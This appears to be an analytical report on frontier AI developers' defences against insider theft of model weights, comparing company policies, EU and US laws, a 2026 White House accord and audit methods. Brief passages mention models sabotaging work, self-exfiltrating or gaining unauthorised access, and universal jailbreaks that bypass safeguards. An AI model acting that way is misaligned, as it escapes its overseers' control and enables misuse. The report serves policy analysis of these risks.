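Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or above for models that could greatly speed up AI research. On RAND's scale, protection against insiders starts at SL3, so Google could follow its recommendation for weapons-related models without claiming protection against its own staff. Its actual security may well be better than it recommends.

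Meta said in February 2025 that it would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team and protect the model against hacking and theft. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could steal the model but doesn't address theft by a member of the team. In August 2025 xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. xAI says it discovered that same month that Xuechen Li had copied its files.

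| Framework | Insiders covered | Models that trigger protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Employees without access to systems that process weights | Those that could help with chemical or biological weapons | Excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Malicious actors inside the company | High capability or above | No stated strength of insider |
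| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Insiders, where it recommends SL3 or above | Those that could greatly speed up AI research | Recommends only SL2 for weapons risks |
| Meta, February 2025 | Staff outside a small team | High risk or above | No stated defence against members of the team |
| xAI, August 2025 | Presumably employees acting alone | Not tied to one capability level | Makes no claim about states |

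The other four companies may have replaced or tightened this wording since 2025, because California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. Companies' reports on individual models add little about staff. For example, Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 assessed harm caused largely by the model's own actions and left out intentional harm by people.

### Anthropic's exception for sophisticated insiders

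Anthropic's exception used to be narrower. In October 2024, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company listed the controls it planned for ASL-3, including fake model weights as bait, regular sweeps for listening devices, simulated insider attacks and a programme to encourage staff to report concerns. At that stage it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

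Anthropic attributes the change to its assessment of the risks, although the timing could suggest that it lowered the standard because it couldn't meet it. The weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. The company thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought too few employees could steal the weights to change the risk much. For models that could automate AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

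Anthropic's point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but its point about numbers is weaker. The number of employees who could steal the weights affects how likely a theft is, but a single thief could put them online. Anyone with enough computing power could then use the model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix this as it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic's reasoning works better for a thief who sells the weights secretly to one buyer.

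Anthropic's two-person approval process still applies to these employees, but the company doesn't claim to stop them. A reader could easily miss this, because the main text of the 2025 policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered and the exception was in the footnote.

### Whether a cloud executive is an insider

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop models of their own. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this probably breached Anthropic's 2025 policy, which promised that the company would be highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". He reasoned that a senior executive at a cloud company could give such a team unlimited physical access to the machines that run Claude, and the team could then extract the weights.

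The exception for sophisticated insiders would cover this only if a rival's executive counts as an insider at Anthropic. Habryka thought no ordinary reader would take the word that way. He didn't think such a theft was likely, and guessed about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, who runs security at Anthropic, replied that ASL-3 protections cover every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, including the cloud, and that the company had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that the May 2025 amendment addressed the criticism.

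Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. He cited the definition of "insider" on CISA's web page, which includes vendors and others with authorised access. He was unsure why the footnote referred to access to *systems that process* weights, since he had understood it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves.

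Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. On his narrower reading, Anthropic promised to stop attacks by a data-centre technician who can touch the machine but has no permission to use the weights, and his impression was that it could stop them.

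Whether a cloud provider could read a customer's data depends partly on the hardware. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of breaking such protections.

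An executive who ordered this theft would risk prison and the company's cloud business, so Anthropic is probably right to worry more about other attackers. But if a senior staff member was unsure what the footnote meant, outsiders were unlikely to know which people it left out.

### The wording now in force

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version doesn't define basic or sophisticated insiders, or list which attackers are in and out of scope. Anthropic still placed sophisticated insiders outside ASL-3 in its risk report that month, so the exception seems to remain in a less prominent place. The company doesn't appear to have published an answer about cloud executives.

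Anthropic's strongest language about insiders applies to a later stage of AI, which would begin when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or when AI doubled the pace of progress in a way that seemed likely to accelerate further. It says that by then a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and would probably include compartments, monitoring and rules for using internal models.

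This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. It also plans ambitious research into protecting weights from the best-resourced attackers.

Anthropic argues against committing alone because a careful developer that paused would leave the least careful ones to set the pace of AI development. This argument is weaker for insider controls than for pauses because a company can restrict its executives' access to weights without stopping research.

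Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that achieves a much better safeguard at similar cost. The promise applies only when there is strong evidence of what the competitor does, which Anthropic will seldom have about insider security because companies keep it secret. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the policy's inclusion of insiders up to the chief executive but called the policy as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

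### The law in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three laws backed by a specific list of measures against insider threats. The list comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to give developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the Code agree to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", as Delaney and colleagues quote it. The Code treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider, which Pistillo and colleagues want US agencies to do too.

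The measures include background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change unreleased model weights, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. Signatories should also run models in isolated environments and check training data for tampering. They can substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. They must describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office, which therefore receives information that the public doesn't.

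Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Anthropic's standard makes an exception for sophisticated insiders, but the Code doesn't. Each signatory sets its own security goal, though, so Anthropic could argue that its controls suit its models' current abilities. The AI Office hasn't publicly said whether it would accept that argument.

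California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by anyone inside or outside the company. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company could presumably write that it does not defend against sophisticated insiders and still comply, as long as that was true.

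The law also doesn't make every published promise binding. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary. It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and that framework covers the protection of weights. A prosecutor would therefore probably have to rely on the compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, whose criticism of the company appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the internal use of models.

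New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as SB 53 on these points.

| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
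| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

No authority seems to have announced a penalty over insider security under any of these laws. This is weak evidence that companies comply, because the EU has been able to impose fines for only four months and New York's law has not yet taken effect. In California, the attorney general would first have to establish what counts as breaking a company's own framework, which is legally unclear according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

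The rules also differ on whether a company must report a theft. Under the EU Code, a signatory has about five days to report a serious breach, such as the removal of its weights. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied a model and quietly sold it, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell California.

### The White House accord

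On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord's four layers.

1. Internal controls monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or gaining access they should not have.
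2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord set no dates. According to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting by the same date. They have not agreed when the auditors must finish.

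The first-layer controls all concern how models behave, so an auditor who kept strictly to the accord could finish without asking which employees can copy the weights. A company could pass the audit while an employee was uploading its files from a work laptop, as Linwei Ding did.

A thorough auditor would probably examine some aspects of employee access anyway. Agents often work through an employee's account, so checking what a model can reach means checking what that employee can reach. An auditor should also ask who can switch a control off. Because of one setting, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had no effect on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and a disgruntled employee could change such a setting on purpose. But none of this would lead an auditor to examine how a company vets staff, handles resignations or protects research notes.

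The companies could close this gap themselves. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could include controls on access to weights in the minimum standards due in January. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. State law may also help. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. How closely these audits examine employee access will depend on the standards the auditors apply.

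### Outside ratings

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so the comparison with older industries doesn't fully explain the low scores.

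The oversight scores matter most here because insiders include the executives who run the controls. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies relied on phrases such as "as appropriate" and that some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

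These scores are a poor guide to insider security. They cover the management of catastrophic risks in general, and protection against theft is only a small part of that. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and warn that documents may not reflect what companies do. A company with strong security but a vague framework would score badly. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so the company's 34% applies to the old version.

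### Why outsiders can rarely check

Published details of insider controls could help a thief, so Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies send regulators a confidential annex with the number of people at each level of access, records of security violations and a description of how they vet staff. Regulators could then compare companies, though they would still rely on the companies' own figures.

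Failures can also stay hidden. The public learned about the contractor filters because Anthropic described them in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and a company that disclosed nothing would have looked better.

Anthropic has gone further than most in inviting outside scrutiny, but only part of it would test controls on staff. About once a year it commissions a third party to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and this review explicitly excludes whether the results were good. Separately, a risk report must be externally reviewed if it covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need. A review is also required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on its safety policy and which approves the reviewers, asks for one, though that review may be private or cover only part of a report.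 In a full public review, the reviewers would together see almost everything and could publish criticism, but the report they review would still be the company's own description of its controls.

Secrecy also limits how much staff can check. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with all employees who held its regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and others with that clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was sensitive enough that it had to be restricted to fewer people as the company grew. This makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer people able to notice that a claim about security is wrong.

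The ASL-3 standard provided for audits that sample how controls work in practice and test attacks by outside experts, with the findings reported to management. Outsiders would learn much more from a published summary of these tests than from a list of controls, especially if an auditor staged thefts of a dummy weights file and reported how many the company stopped.

The auditor would need to stage many thefts. If a company stops each attempt independently with probability *d*, it stops *n* in a row with probability *d*^*n*. A company that stops only 74% of thefts has a 5% chance of stopping ten out of ten, so a perfect score on ten attempts rules out only rates below about 74% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates below 95% with the same confidence would take 59 attempts, all of them stopped. The result would apply only to the kinds of theft the auditor tried. It would show little about whether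 the company could stop an engineer from passing on a training method from memory, because an auditor has no comparable way to test for that.
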